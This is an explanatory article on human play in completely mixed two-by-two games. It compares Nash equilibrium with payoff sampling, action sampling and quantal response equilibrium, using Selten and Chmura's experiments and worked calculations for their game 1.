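# Human play in completely mixed games: procedural solutions, Nash equilibrium and evolutionary explanations

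## Completely mixed games and what Nash equilibrium predicts in them

A completely mixed game has only one Nash equilibrium, and in it every player plays every action with positive probability. A familiar example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player loses if the opponent can predict their choice, so in the only equilibrium both players choose heads half the time. Ticket inspections, penalty kicks and surprise attacks have a similar structure.

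Psychologists and economists have run completely mixed games in laboratories since the 1950s, partly because theory yields a single prediction for them. Researchers have long argued about how good that prediction is. *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2-Games* (Selten and Chmura, 2008) compared Nash equilibrium with solutions built on simple choice procedures and found that the procedural solutions came closer to what people did in twelve such games. Reinhard Selten (1930–2016) was a German economist who shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics with John Nash and John Harsanyi for work on equilibrium in games. He also founded a laboratory for experimental economics in Bonn, and he long held that the theory he had helped to build described people's decisions poorly.

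### The two-by-two case

A game in normal form has a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The players choose at the same time. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's actions, and a best reply is a strategy that earns the most, on average, against the others' strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

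In a two-player constant-sum game, the payoffs always add up to the same total, so one player's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that each player in such a game has a strategy that guarantees a certain average payoff against any opponent. In a Nash equilibrium of these games, both players use such a strategy, so experimenters often call the prediction "minimax".

The smallest completely mixed games have two players with two actions each. Player 1 chooses U (up) or D (down), and player 2 chooses L (left) or R (right). Let p be the probability of U and q the probability of L. Four positive numbers, the payoff differences, carry everything that matters for the equilibrium. Player 1 does better with U when the opponent plays L, by an amount cL, and better with D when the opponent plays R, by cR. Player 2 does better with R against U, by dU, and better with L against D,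 by dD. With a and b for the payoffs that the differences add to, and player 1's payoff first in each cell, the game looks like this:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | aL + cL, bU | aR, bU + dU |
| **D** | aL, bD + dD | aR + cR, bD |

No pair of definite actions is an equilibrium. At UL, player 2 gains by switching to R; at UR, player 1 gains by switching to D; at DR, player 2 gains by switching to L; and at DL, player 1 gains by switching to U. An equilibrium also cannot have only one player mixing, because each definite action has a single best reply. Both players must therefore mix, and a player is willing to mix only if both actions earn the same on average.

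That requirement yields the formulas. Against a player 2 who chooses L with probability q, player 1 gains cL by playing U in a fraction q of cases and gains cR by playing D in the remaining 1 − q. The two actions earn the same when q·cL = (1 − q)·cR. For player 2 the corresponding condition is p·dU = (1 − p)·dD. Solving each equation gives

p = dD / (dU + dD) and q = cR / (cL + cR).

Game 1, the first of the twelve that Selten and Chmura put in front of subjects, has these payoffs:

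| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 10, 8 | 0, 18 |
| **D** | 9, 9 | 10, 8 |

The payoffs in every cell add up to 18, so the game is constant-sum. The differences are cL = 10 − 9 = 1, cR = 10 − 0 = 10, dU = 18 − 8 = 10 and dD = 9 − 8 = 1. Hence p = 1/11 and q = 10/11, or about (0.091, 0.909). In equilibrium, player 1 almost always plays D, player 2 almost always plays L, and the outcome is DL about 83% of the time.

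Player 1 has little to gain from playing the equilibrium mixture. At equilibrium, player 1 earns 100/11 (about 9.09) points a round from U, from D, or from any mixture of the two. Playing D every time guarantees 9 points, so the equilibrium mixture raises the guarantee by only about 0.09 points. Erev, Roth and colleagues (2007), in *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations*, regard mixed equilibria in general as a hard test for the theory because no player has a positive incentive to play the equilibrium mixture once the opponent is in equilibrium.

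### A player's own payoffs drop out

The formula for p contains only player 2's payoff differences, and the formula for q contains only player 1's. How often a player should choose an action therefore does not depend on what that player earns from it.

Suppose the experimenter doubles player 1's payoff in cell UL of game 1, from 10 to 20, and changes nothing else. Then cL rises from 1 to 11 and q falls from 10/11 to 10/21, about 0.48, but p stays at 1/11. Nash equilibrium therefore predicts that player 1 will play U as rarely as before, even though U now pays more against L, and that player 2, whose payoffs have not changed, will go from playing L about nine times in ten to playing it slightly less than half the time.

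If player 1 responded to the larger prize by playing U more than one time in eleven, player 2's best reply would always be R, and player 1 would never receive the prize. Only a fall in q can make player 1 indifferent between U and D again. Most people nonetheless expect an action to become more popular when its reward goes up. Selten and Chmura call the independence of a player's equilibrium probabilities from their own payoffs a well-known counterintuitive property of Nash equilibrium, and note that experimental findings tend to support the intuition.

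*Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* (2023) describes a one-shot experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt in which fifty subjects played three versions of matching pennies. The column player's payoffs were the same in all three, so the equilibrium for the row player was always an even split between Top and Bottom. Row players did split almost evenly in the symmetric version. But 96% chose Top when one of its payoffs was much the largest, and 92% chose Bottom when the largest payoff was there. Subjects had no chance to learn how their opponents behaved, so the experiment leaves open whether this effect of players' own payoffs would last over a few hundred rounds.

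### Advice for one play, or the resting state of two populations

The mixed equilibrium (0.091, 0.909) can be read in different ways. One is as advice to a rational person who will play the game once to use a random device that picks U one time in eleven. This advice is well justified in constant-sum games, where it secures an average of 9.09 points against anyone. It is less clearly good advice against real opponents. If player 2 plays L only 80% of the time, U earns 8 points on average and D earns 9.2, so player 1 would do better never to play U.

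The equilibrium needs much stronger assumptions to describe what people will do in a single play. Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, gives two of them, that every player maximises and that every player's expectations about the others are correct. He finds no convincing account of how people could form correct expectations just by thinking about a game. He finds it more persuasive that they learn. On his view, an equilibrium is the steady state of a community of people who are "myopically groping toward maximizing behavior", adjusting to what has succeeded without working out how the others are adjusting.

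In the population reading of the equilibrium, members of one large group, the player 1s, are repeatedly matched at random with members of another, the player 2s. Here p is the share of U among all the choices that the player 1s make, so no individual has to randomise. If 100 out of 1,100 player 1s always play U and the other 1,000 always play D, then p is 1/11, and a player 2 who meets them at random faces the same odds as against a single player who plays U with probability 1/11. At (0.091, 0.909) both actions earn the same on average in both groups, so nobody has a reason to switch, though the groups may never reach that point.

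Selten and Chmura use the term "stationary concept" for a rule that predicts the long-run frequencies of actions without modelling the learning that leads to them. Nash equilibrium under the population reading is one such rule, and it needs no information beyond the payoffs. They prefer such rules to full models of learning because a learning model has many details that can affect its results, and working out its implications may take a huge number of simulations.

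A stationary concept need not assume that people optimise against correct beliefs. A procedurally rational player chooses by a definite, simple procedure, such as trying each action a few times and keeping the one that gave the higher payoff. A population of such players also has stationary action frequencies, which generally differ from the Nash frequencies.

Laboratory experiments can test the population reading fairly directly. Experimenters can assign subjects to the two roles, rematch them at random every round for a couple of hundred rounds, pay them by results, and compare the observed frequencies (p, q) with the predicted ones. The advice reading is harder to refute this way, because advice can be good even if people don't follow it.

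### The evidence before 2008

Equilibrium predicted play poorly in the early experiments, and by the 1960s psychologists had also tried and rejected simple learning models. In 1987 Barry O'Neill criticised the older studies and ran a constant-sum game in which each player had four cards and could only win or lose, so attitudes to risk could not distort the prediction. Play came close to equilibrium. According to the lecture slides *Mixed-Strategy Equilibrium (MSE)*, the minimax frequency for two of the cards is 20% each, and subjects played them 22.1% and 21.5% of the time.

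Brown and Rosenthal (1990) reanalysed O'Neill's data in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis* and found much less support for minimax. Minimax players should choose independently each round, but the subjects' choices were correlated over time, and several subjects reacted to their opponents' past moves. Experience did not bring them closer to minimax. O'Neill replied in 1991 that a theory can fail to be exactly right and still be a good approximation, and that evidence of the first failing is no evidence of the second. His point was fair, and the two sides were partly addressing different claims. Correlated choices contradict the claim that each person randomises independently each round, but they are much weaker evidence against a claim about overall frequencies, which can be about right even when no individual randomises as minimax requires.

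In *Games with unique, mixed strategy equilibria*, Ochs (1995) had subjects repeatedly play games that differed in one player's payoffs. That player's choice frequencies shifted with the payoffs, although the equilibrium predicted that they would stay the same. Because the effect appeared in repeated play, it was not just a matter of first reactions. Later reviewers have nonetheless counted the experiment among those in which the equilibrium predicted frequencies fairly well.

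In *Predicting How People Play Games*, Erev and Roth (1998) tried to move beyond disputes over single experiments by collecting every experiment they could find in which people played at least 100 rounds of a game with a unique mixed equilibrium. A reinforcement learning model, in which people become more likely to repeat choices that have earned high payoffs, predicted play better than equilibrium did, even with only one adjustable parameter. In some of the games, they wrote, "the equilibrium prediction does very badly". But the games were not a random sample, because each experimenter had chosen them for a purpose, and equilibrium predicted play much less accurately in some experimenters' games than in others'.

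The main defence came from Binmore, Swierzbinski and Proulx (2001). *Does Minimax Work?* found experimental support for minimax in two-person zero-sum games. Selten and Chmura did not dispute the data, but they argued that it is hard to judge how good a fit is without another stationary concept to compare it with. This seems right, because a prediction that misses by five percentage points can look good if nobody has compared it with one that misses by two.

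Erev and colleagues randomly drew 40 two-by-two constant-sum games with a unique mixed equilibrium and had pairs of subjects play one game each for 500 rounds. They then estimated how many other pairs one would have to observe in a game for their average to predict a new pair as well as a theory did. For equilibrium, the estimate was less than one pair over all 500 rounds and between one and two pairs over the last hundred. For every rival model they tried, it was more than ten pairs in those last rounds. The pairs were fixed, so a subject could try to predict one particular opponent, which doesn't quite fit the population interpretation of equilibrium, but the estimates for equilibrium are still very low.

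*Minimax across a population of games* (Erev, Roth and Slonim, 2016) convincingly explains why careful researchers had reached such different conclusions. In ten of those random games, the further the equilibrium was from an even split between the actions, the further behaviour was from the equilibrium. The same pattern appears in the earlier literature. In the most lopsided of the ten games, the row player should have chosen the action labelled A 98.5% of the time and the column player 20.6%. In the first hundred rounds, they chose it 79.8% and 63.3% of the time. When the equilibrium is close to an even split, it predicts behaviour well, but so would almost any theory, including one in which people choose each action half the time.

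The choice of games therefore determines whether an experiment can tell theories apart. Erev, Roth and Slonim measure how lopsided a game is by the straight-line distance of its equilibrium from (0.5, 0.5). That distance is 0.57 for their most lopsided game and 0.58 for game 1.

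## Payoff sampling, the procedurally rational solution

One of the procedural solutions that Selten and Chmura tested comes from Osborne and Rubinstein's *Games with Procedurally Rational Players* (1998), which describes a player who tries each of her actions once and then settles on the one that gave the highest payoff. Their example is a driver who is new to a town and has several routes to work. She knows that other people use the roads, but not which road is the most congested, so she drives each route once, or a few times, and keeps the one that went best. She may miss the best route because she happened to try it on the day of a baseball game. Once she has settled on a route, she becomes part of the traffic that the next newcomer meets.

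A newcomer to game 1 would play U once and D once, usually against different opponents. Most of the solution's odd properties arise because these opponents may choose different actions.

### Real trials and imagined ones

Osborne and Rubinstein write that the player samples her actions "literally or virtually". In the literal version, pairs from a large population meet occasionally to play the game. Each newcomer tries every action, then sticks with the one that gave the highest payoff. The population is in equilibrium when, for each action, the share of newcomers who settle on it equals the share of existing members who use it, so new arrivals do not change the frequencies.

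The frequencies in this definition include only settled choices, not the trials, which in a two-action game are always half U and half D. If a laboratory subject tries each action six times at the start of 200 rounds, the trials make up 6% of her play and barely affect the prediction's accuracy. If she keeps resampling, the trials would pull the observed frequencies towards an even split.

In the virtual version, the player mentally connects actions with consequences, drawing on similar games, observations of other people or lessons from school. One person who has to bargain may remember that toughness won and softness lost, while another remembers the reverse. Osborne and Rubinstein do not describe the mental process. They assume only that the probability of a player linking a consequence to an action equals the probability that the action would produce it, given the opponents' actual behaviour.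 They compare this to the assumption in Nash equilibrium that beliefs about the opponent are correct.

*Coordinating cooperation in stag-hunt game* (Bairagya and Chakraborty, 2025) describes a player who has a belief about how likely the opponent is to choose a given action. For each of her own actions, she separately imagines flipping a coin weighted by that belief, then compares the resulting payoffs. As the number of flips grows, her average for each action approaches its expected payoff, and she chooses as an ordinary maximiser would. This is hard to believe as psychology, because a player who has a belief and knows the payoffs could work out which action is better on average, and it is not clear why she would flip imaginary coins instead. The literal version, in which players actually try each action, is more natural for an experiment with many rounds.

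### The equilibrium as a fixed point

Let α(a) be the share of the population that uses action a. Let w(a, α) be the probability that a pays the most when a player tries every action once, each time against an opponent drawn at random from that population. If several actions tie for the best payoff, each of them wins with equal probability. Osborne and Rubinstein define an S(1) equilibrium as a set of frequencies with

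w(a, α) = α(a) for every action a.

In an S(n) equilibrium, each player tries every action n times and chooses the one with the highest total payoff. The action frequencies α are an equilibrium if players who sample against them choose actions with those same frequencies. In a game with two roles, such as game 1, this must hold for each role when its players sample against the other role's frequencies.

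Every finite game has at least one such equilibrium. The rule that turns α into the winning probabilities is continuous and always produces another set of frequencies, so by Brouwer's fixed point theorem it leaves at least one α unchanged. A game can have many equilibria. For example, if action a pays 4 against a and 1 against b, while action b pays 3 against a and 2 against b, then a wins exactly when its one trial meets an opponent who plays a, so every set of frequencies is an equilibrium. Selten and Chmura prove that completely mixed two-by-two games have exactly one equilibrium for each n. In these games p rises with q while q falls with p, so the two curves can cross only once.

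### Game 1 with one trial of each action

In game 1, U pays player 1 10 points against L and nothing against R, while D pays 9 against L and 10 against R. Player 1's two trials can turn out in four ways:

| U's trial meets | D's trial meets | Probability | U pays | D pays | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | L | q² | 10 | 9 | U |
| L | R | q(1 − q) | 10 | 10 | tie |
| R | L | (1 − q)q | 0 | 9 | D |
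| R | R | (1 − q)² | 0 | 10 | D |

U therefore wins with probability q² + q(1 − q)/2, which gives the equilibrium condition

p = q(1 + q)/2.

For player 2, L pays 8 against U and 9 against D, while R pays 18 against U and 8 against D. L wins if both trials meet D, which has probability (1 − p)². The trials tie at 8 points each if L meets U and R meets D, which has probability p(1 − p). Hence

q = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)/2 = (1 − p)(1 − p/2).

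The only solution to the two equations is (p, q) ≈ (0.379, 0.504), whereas Nash equilibrium predicts (0.091, 0.909). Under payoff sampling, player 1 therefore plays U about four times as often as in Nash equilibrium, and player 2 plays L about half the time instead of about 91% of the time.

A population of samplers cannot stay at the Nash frequencies. At (0.091, 0.909), U and D both pay player 1 about 9.09 on average. U pays 10 points ten times in eleven and nothing the other time, while D pays 9 points ten times in eleven and 10 the other time. A small sample usually misses the rare outcome in which U pays nothing. Someone who tries each action once will most likely see U pay 10 and D pay 9, and by the formula above she chooses U 87% of the time. Selten and Chmura calculate that she would still choose U 56% of the time after six trials of each action.

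Ties matter a good deal when n = 1. At (0.38, 0.50), a quarter of player 1s see both actions pay 10. The first condition would be p = q if these players all chose U and p = q² if they all chose D. The 1998 definition already breaks ties with equal probability, although Selten and Chmura write that the 1998 model left the matter open and present this rule as their own addition.

### More trials

For n trials, let i be the number of opponents who chose L while player 1 was trying U, and j the number who chose L while she was trying D. In the notation for payoffs introduced earlier, her totals are

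U: i(aL + cL) + (n − i)aR, and D: j·aL + (n − j)(aR + cR).

Both i and j follow a binomial distribution. The probability that exactly i of n opponents choose L is B(i, q) = C(n, i) qⁱ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i out of n. So

p = Σ B(i, q) · B(j, q) · β(i, j),

where the sum runs over all i and j from 0 to n, and β is 1 if the total for U is higher, ½ if the totals are equal and 0 otherwise. For player 2, let r and s be the numbers of opponents who chose U during her trials of L and of R. Her totals are

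L: r·bU + (n − r)(bD + dD), and R: s(bU + dU) + (n − s)bD,

and q is the corresponding sum over r and s, with p in place of q and with L's wins counted instead of U's.

In general only a computer can solve these equations, but in game 1 they become simple when n is below 10. One meeting with R costs a player who is trying U 10 points, and D can never fall that far behind its maximum in fewer than ten trials. U therefore wins only if every one of its n trials meets L. In the same way, L wins for player 2 only if none of her n trials of R meets U and collects the 18 points. With the ties included,

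p = qⁿ[1 − (1 − q)ⁿ/2] and q = (1 − p)ⁿ[1 − pⁿ/2].

Solving these equations, and the full sums for n = 20, gives the following predictions for game 1:

| Trials of each action | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.379 | 0.504 |
| 2 | 0.256 | 0.536 |
| 3 | 0.173 | 0.565 |
| 4 | 0.122 | 0.593 |
| 6 | 0.071 | 0.643 |
| 9 | 0.039 | 0.698 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.782 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.091 | 0.909 |

Selten and Chmura used n = 6, which fitted their data best, and published (0.071, 0.645) for this game. Going from one trial to six lowers p from 0.38 to 0.07 because each extra trial of U is another chance of getting nothing. If q were one half, a single trial of U would meet L half the time, but six trials would all meet L less than 2% of the time, so player 1s would almost stop playing U. Player 2s would then seldom collect the 18 points that make R attractive, and more of them would settle on L. That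 would make U somewhat safer, and the two effects balance at q ≈ 0.64, where about 7% of player 1s meet L in all six trials of U, as they must to choose it.

The S(1) prediction also depends only on the order of payoffs, not their size, because players try each action once. If player 1 earned 8 points instead of 0 from playing U against R, the S(1) prediction would not change, although the Nash value of q would fall from 10/11 to 2/3. From n = 2 onwards, players add up payoffs, so the size of a loss matters.

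Osborne and Rubinstein prove that if S(n) equilibria converge as n grows without limit, they converge to a Nash equilibrium. With enough trials, an action with a lower average payoff almost never comes out ahead, so hardly anyone uses it. If a game has only one Nash equilibrium, the S(n) equilibria must converge to it. Convergence is slow in game 1, where the probability of U drops below its Nash value at n = 6 and is still only about half that value at n = 20, by which point U can come out ahead in a player's trials even after one meeting with R.

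In games with several Nash equilibria, sampling may lead to only some of them. Osborne and Rubinstein also give a game in which sampling each action more times lowers the average payoff. Against the top action, both actions give a payoff of 0. Against the bottom action, the top action gives 2 and the bottom action gives 1. When players try each action once, about 59% choose the top action and the average payoff is about 0.66. As the number of trials n grows, the share choosing the top action approaches 100% and the average payoff approaches 0.

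### Dominated actions

An action is strictly dominated if another action gives a higher payoff whatever the opponents do. Players never use such an action in a Nash equilibrium, but samplers sometimes do, because they try each action against a different opponent.

With two players, two actions and one trial of each action, a dominated action can't be used in equilibrium. A dominated action b can match or beat the better action a only if the opponents in the two trials choose different actions, and in only one of the two ways this can happen. The probability that b wins is therefore at most α(a)α(b), which is smaller than α(b) unless nobody uses b.

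When players have three actions, an S(1) equilibrium can include dominated ones. In one of Osborne and Rubinstein's examples, two people have two books each. Each person values her own books at 1 apiece and the other person's at 3, and decides how many books to give away with no promise of getting any back. Each does best by giving nothing, whatever the other does. In one S(1) equilibrium nobody gives, but in another 52% of people give nothing, 28% give one book and 20% give both. Some people happened to meet a generous partner when they tried giving and a mean one when they tried keeping their books, so they wrongly concluded that giving was better. *Stability of Equilibria in Games with Procedurally Rational Players* (Sethi 2000) showed that equilibria with dominated actions can also be stable, so a population need not drift away from them.

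More trials do not always bring play closer to Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*, Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich (2020) set the payoff from mutual cooperation at 1 and from mutual defection at 0. Defecting against a cooperator earns 1 + g, and cooperating against a defector earns −l. With one trial of each action, everyone ends up defecting. With k trials, where k is at least 2 and both g and l are below 1/(k − 1), between 28% and 50% of players cooperate. A player then chooses cooperation whenever its trials happened to meet more cooperators than the trials of defection did. For fixed g and l, the condition fails once k is large enough, so the result is consistent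 with the solution approaching Nash equilibrium as k grows.

Lecture slides by Sethi (2019), titled *Rationality and Complexity in Games*, describe a game in which three people each decide whether to contribute to a common project. Each contribution returns more to the contributor than they put in, so contributing is best for both the individual and the group. Yet with one trial of each action, 28% of people don't contribute.

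Osborne and Rubinstein prove, however, that players never use a dominated action more often than the action that dominates it. Completely mixed two-by-two games have no dominated actions, so laboratory play in them cannot test this part of the theory. Still, the use of dominated actions makes the procedure hard to accept as a description of people who can read the payoff table and would notice that one action is always worse.

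### Changes that leave Nash equilibrium alone

Adding 4 points to both of player 1's payoffs in column R of game 1 raises U's payoff there from 0 to 4 and D's from 10 to 14. The payoff differences cL and cR are still 1 and 10, so the Nash prediction does not change. When player 2 plays R, player 1 gets the extra 4 points whichever row she chooses, so they give her no reason to switch.

A sampler may still switch, because she compares payoffs from different columns. If player 1's trial of U meets L and her trial of D meets R, both actions used to give 10, but now D gives 14 and she chooses it. With one trial of each action, player 1's condition changes from p = q(1 + q)/2 to p = q². Adding 4 points to player 2's payoffs in row U also breaks a tie. If player 2's trial of L meets U and her trial of R meets D, both actions used to give 8, but now L gives 12 and she chooses it. Player 2's condition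 changes from q = (1 − p)(1 − p/2) to q = 1 − p. Together, these changes move the S(1) equilibrium from (0.38, 0.50) to (0.38, 0.62).

Selten and Chmura made exactly these two changes to turn game 1 into game 7, and they built the other five non-constant-sum games in the same way. Each pair tests payoff sampling against theories that predict the same play in both games. Their published predictions for n = 6 are (0.071, 0.645) for game 1 and (0.056, 0.691) for game 7. The equations give slightly different numbers, (0.071, 0.643) and (0.060, 0.691). Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) acknowledge computational errors in the 2008 paper in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2 Games*, a reply to a correction.

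The number of available actions also matters. In another of Osborne and Rubinstein's games, players use the bottom action half the time in both Nash and S(1) equilibrium. Listing the top action twice under different names leaves the bottom action's share at one half in Nash equilibrium but lowers it to 38% in S(1) equilibrium. The copy gives the top action an extra chance to produce the best result.

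### What the player knows, and Simon's idea of procedural rationality

Taken literally, the procedure requires a player to know only which actions she has and to see her own payoff after each trial. She need not know the payoff table, what her opponents chose or earned, or even that she is in a game. A Nash player, by contrast, needs a correct belief about how often the opponents choose each action. The low knowledge requirement makes payoff sampling an attractive model of drivers in a new town. In the Bonn experiment, though, subjects saw the full payoff table and learned the opponent's choice after every round, so a sampler there would have been ignoring useful information.

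The theory does not fix the number of trials, n. Selten and colleagues note that the best-fitting estimate of n ranged from 1 to 6 across the data sets in the dispute over their results. In game 1, the predicted p falls from 0.38 at n = 1 to 0.07 at n = 6, so the theory makes a sharp prediction only for a given n.

The phrase "procedural rationality" comes from Herbert Simon, the American economist and psychologist who did most to bring the limits of human thinking into economics. Simon used it for decisions that result from appropriate deliberation, given what a person knows and can work out, and contrasted it with choosing the action that is in fact best. It was a standard for judging how people think, including how they decide when to stop searching. In Simon's own models, people often accept the first option that is good enough.

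Osborne and Rubinstein's player, by contrast, follows one fixed procedure. She makes the same number of trials whatever the stakes, and she chooses the action that gave the best result instead of stopping at a satisfactory result. They point out that she still optimises, given her preferences and her beliefs about her actions. Her rationality is limited only in how she forms those beliefs. The model does not require the procedure to suit the problem. By Simon's standard, trying each route once may be sensible for the driver, but trying U once may be careless for a player who can see the payoff table.

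## Three rival accounts: action sampling, quantal response and impulse balance

A player who can see the payoff table of game 1 can work out the average payoff of U from how often her opponents choose L, without trying U herself. Action sampling describes a player who estimates this frequency from a handful of observations and then works out which action is better. Quantal response describes players who know how often opponents choose L but still sometimes pick the worse action. Impulse balance describes players who lean towards whichever action would have given a higher payoff in the rounds they have just played, without working out averages. Selten and Chmura tested these three accounts alongside payoff sampling and Nash equilibrium.

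### Action sampling

An action sampler observes n past choices by opponents and plays a best reply to them. If both actions would have earned the same against the sample, she chooses each with probability one half. In an action-sampling equilibrium, two large populations of such players produce the same frequencies they sample from. Selten devised the concept, and Selten and Chmura called it "sample-7 equilibrium" in a 2005 version of their paper. They noted that Osborne and Rubinstein had used similar sampling in a model of voting. Osawa (2026), in *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*, credits Osborne and Rubinstein with the general idea.

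Unlike a payoff sampler, an action sampler judges both actions against the same sample of opponents. She therefore never plays a strictly dominated action, because it does worse against every possible sample.

Suppose that k of the n opponents in player 1's sample chose L. Against those k, U would have earned her cL more than D each time, and against the other n − k it would have earned cR less. She plays U if k·cL is larger than (n − k)·cR, and D if it is smaller. Player 2 counts the number m of opponents who chose D, and plays L if m·dD is larger than (n − m)·dU. The equilibrium conditions are

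p = Σ B(k, q)·g(k) and q = Σ B(m, 1 − p)·h(m),

where the sums run from 0 to n and B is the binomial probability from the last section. The factor g(k) is 1 if the sample favours U, ½ if it favours neither action and 0 if it favours D, and h(m) does the same for L.

In game 1, cL is 1 and cR is 10. If player 1 sees six L's and one R, U would have gained her 6 points and cost her 10, so she plays D. With n = 7 she plays U only if all seven opponents chose L. Player 2 likewise plays L only if all seven of the opponents she observed chose D, since a single U would have given R a 10-point advantage. Hence

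p = q⁷ and q = (1 − p)⁷,

and the solution is (p, q) ≈ (0.057, 0.664). When 66.4% of player 2s choose L, seven L's in a row turn up about 5.7% of the time.

Changing the number of observations gives these predictions for game 1:

| Observations | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.176 | 0.560 |
| 7 | 0.057 | 0.664 |
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.712 |
| 11 | 0.059 | 0.690 |
| 12 | 0.090 | 0.704 |
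| 20 | 0.044 | 0.778 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.091 | 0.909 |

The value of p falls steadily up to ten observations and then almost triples by twelve. Up to ten, a single R in the sample outweighs all the L's, because the L's bring at most nine gains of 1 point and the R brings a loss of 10. With eleven observations, ten L's and one R balance exactly. With twelve, eleven L's outweigh one R, so player 1 can see an unfavourable choice and still play U. As n rises further, samples with one R become rarer, and p falls again until she can see two R's and still play U. The prediction for p almost equals the Nash value at n = 12 only because of where the jumps in p happen to fall. The prediction for q is still 0.2 too low.

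Predictions also move in steps when payoffs change. Selten and Chmura show that player 1's payoffs matter only through the smallest number of L's in a sample that makes U the better reply, and the same holds for player 2 and D's. With seven observations, each number can only run from 1 to 7. If no sample leaves a player indifferent, there are only 49 possible predictions for all completely mixed two-by-two games with this pattern of best replies. Raising player 1's payoff at UL in game 1 from 10 to 10.5 changes nothing. Raising it to 11 makes U the better reply even when one of the seven observations is R, and the prediction jumps from (0.057, 0.664) to (0.086, 0.532). Real people probably respond more smoothly, if only because they do not all use samples of the same size.

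#### Why seven?

Selten chose a sample size of seven because of a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller, "The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two", on how much information people can process at once. Many readers take from it that short-term memory holds about seven items. If players remember roughly seven of their opponents' choices, seven is a natural sample size, and fixing it leaves the theory with no parameter to fit. Selten and Chmura called this reasoning "admittedly quite weak", but pilot experiments supported it. When they later compared sample sizes from 2 to 10 on their main data, seven fitted best.

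In a comment also titled *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, Christoph Brunner, Colin Camerer and Jacob Goeree (2011) corrected errors in the original calculations, and the agreement disappeared. The corrected best-fitting sample size is 12, according to Noti's *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (2021), which uses all these concepts to infer people's unknown payoffs from their choices. This is outside the range Selten and Chmura compared, and well outside Miller's "plus or minus two".

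The link to memory was loose in any case. Miller's number describes how many items a person can hold in mind for a moment, but a player in a long game can form a rough idea of how often opponents choose L without recalling particular rounds. In some of the Bonn sessions, subjects took a short-term memory test before playing. The results might have shown whether people with better memories behaved as if they drew larger samples, but Selten and Chmura did not use them.

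#### What the player needs to know

An action sampler must know her own payoffs and see what her opponents chose. She can ignore their payoffs and need not think of them as having goals. This is more information than a payoff sampler needs, but the Bonn subjects had it.

In *Learning in experimental 2 × 2 games*, Chmura, Goerg and Selten (2012) turn action sampling into a learning rule. In each round the player draws n of the opponents' earlier choices at random, with replacement, and best-replies to them. A choice from round 3 is as likely to come up in round 150 as one from round 149. The rule resembles fictitious play, an old model in which players best-reply to the opponents' whole record. A population of fictitious players settles at Nash equilibrium in two-by-two games, so action samplers depart from it because each of them looks at only a small part of the record.

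At the Nash frequencies of game 1, U and D earn the same on average, but a sample of seven has about a 51% chance of containing only L's. Under action sampling, about half of player 1s would therefore choose U, compared with one in eleven in equilibrium. Player 2s would switch to R in response, and the population would leave the Nash frequencies.

### Quantal response

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium in 1995. Their players make mistakes, but they make a mistake less often when it would lower their payoff more. The idea that people choose better options more often, though not always, comes from mathematical psychology and statistics. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, say that McKelvey and Palfrey combined this idea with equilibrium, so that players' beliefs must match the noisy choices that result from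 them. Each player therefore takes the others' mistakes into account.

In the usual version, the logit form, the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of λ times its expected payoff. Write E(U) for player 1's expected payoff from U against the actual frequency q, and so on for the other actions. Then

p = e^(λE(U)) / (e^(λE(U)) + e^(λE(D))) and q = e^(λE(L)) / (e^(λE(L)) + e^(λE(R))).

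Dividing each fraction through by its numerator leaves only the differences in expected payoffs:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(λ[(1 − q)cR − q·cL])) and q = 1 / (1 + e^(λ[p·dU − (1 − p)dD])).

The parameter λ measures precision. At λ = 0, payoffs have no influence and players choose each action with probability one half. As λ grows, the probability of choosing the better action approaches one. *S Equilibrium* (2023) draws the equilibria for all values of λ as a curve that starts at equal probabilities and ends at a Nash equilibrium. In the corrected calculations that Noti reports, λ = 1.05 fits the Bonn data best. At that value, a player chooses the better action about 74% of the time if it pays one point more on average, and about 96% of the time if it pays three points more.

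For game 1 the two conditions become

p = 1 / (1 + e^(λ(10 − 11q))) and q = 1 / (1 + e^(λ(11p − 1))).

At λ = 1.05 the quantal response equations have the solution (p, q) ≈ (0.042, 0.638). There U earns player 1 an average of 6.4 points and D earns 9.4, so she rarely makes the mistake of choosing U. Player 2 earns 9.0 from L and 8.4 from R. The difference is small, so player 2 chooses R more than a third of the time.

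| λ | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.370 | 0.424 |
| 0.5 | 0.094 | 0.496 |
| 1.05 | 0.042 | 0.638 |
| 2 | 0.038 | 0.762 |
| 8.84 | 0.070 | 0.882 |
| No limit (Nash) | 0.091 | 0.909 |

Even at low precision, player 2 favours R, because player 1 still plays U often enough for the 18-point payoff to matter. As λ rises, player 1 plays U less and less, since it earns nothing against R. This gives player 2 less reason to play R, so q rises. Once q is close to 10/11, U earns nearly as much as D, and player 1 starts playing it more often again. So p first falls far below its Nash value and then rises to it. The row for λ = 8.84 shows the value that Selten and Chmura originally reported as the best fit, at which quantal response hardly differs from Nash equilibrium in game 1.

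#### Units, stakes and the choice of λ

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves each player's best replies unchanged, so the Nash equilibrium does not change. The predictions of the two sampling concepts do not change either. The quantal response prediction does, because λ multiplies payoffs in the exponent, so doubling all payoffs has the same effect as doubling λ. With λ held at 1.05, doubling every payoff in game 1 moves the prediction from (0.042, 0.638) to (0.039, 0.770).

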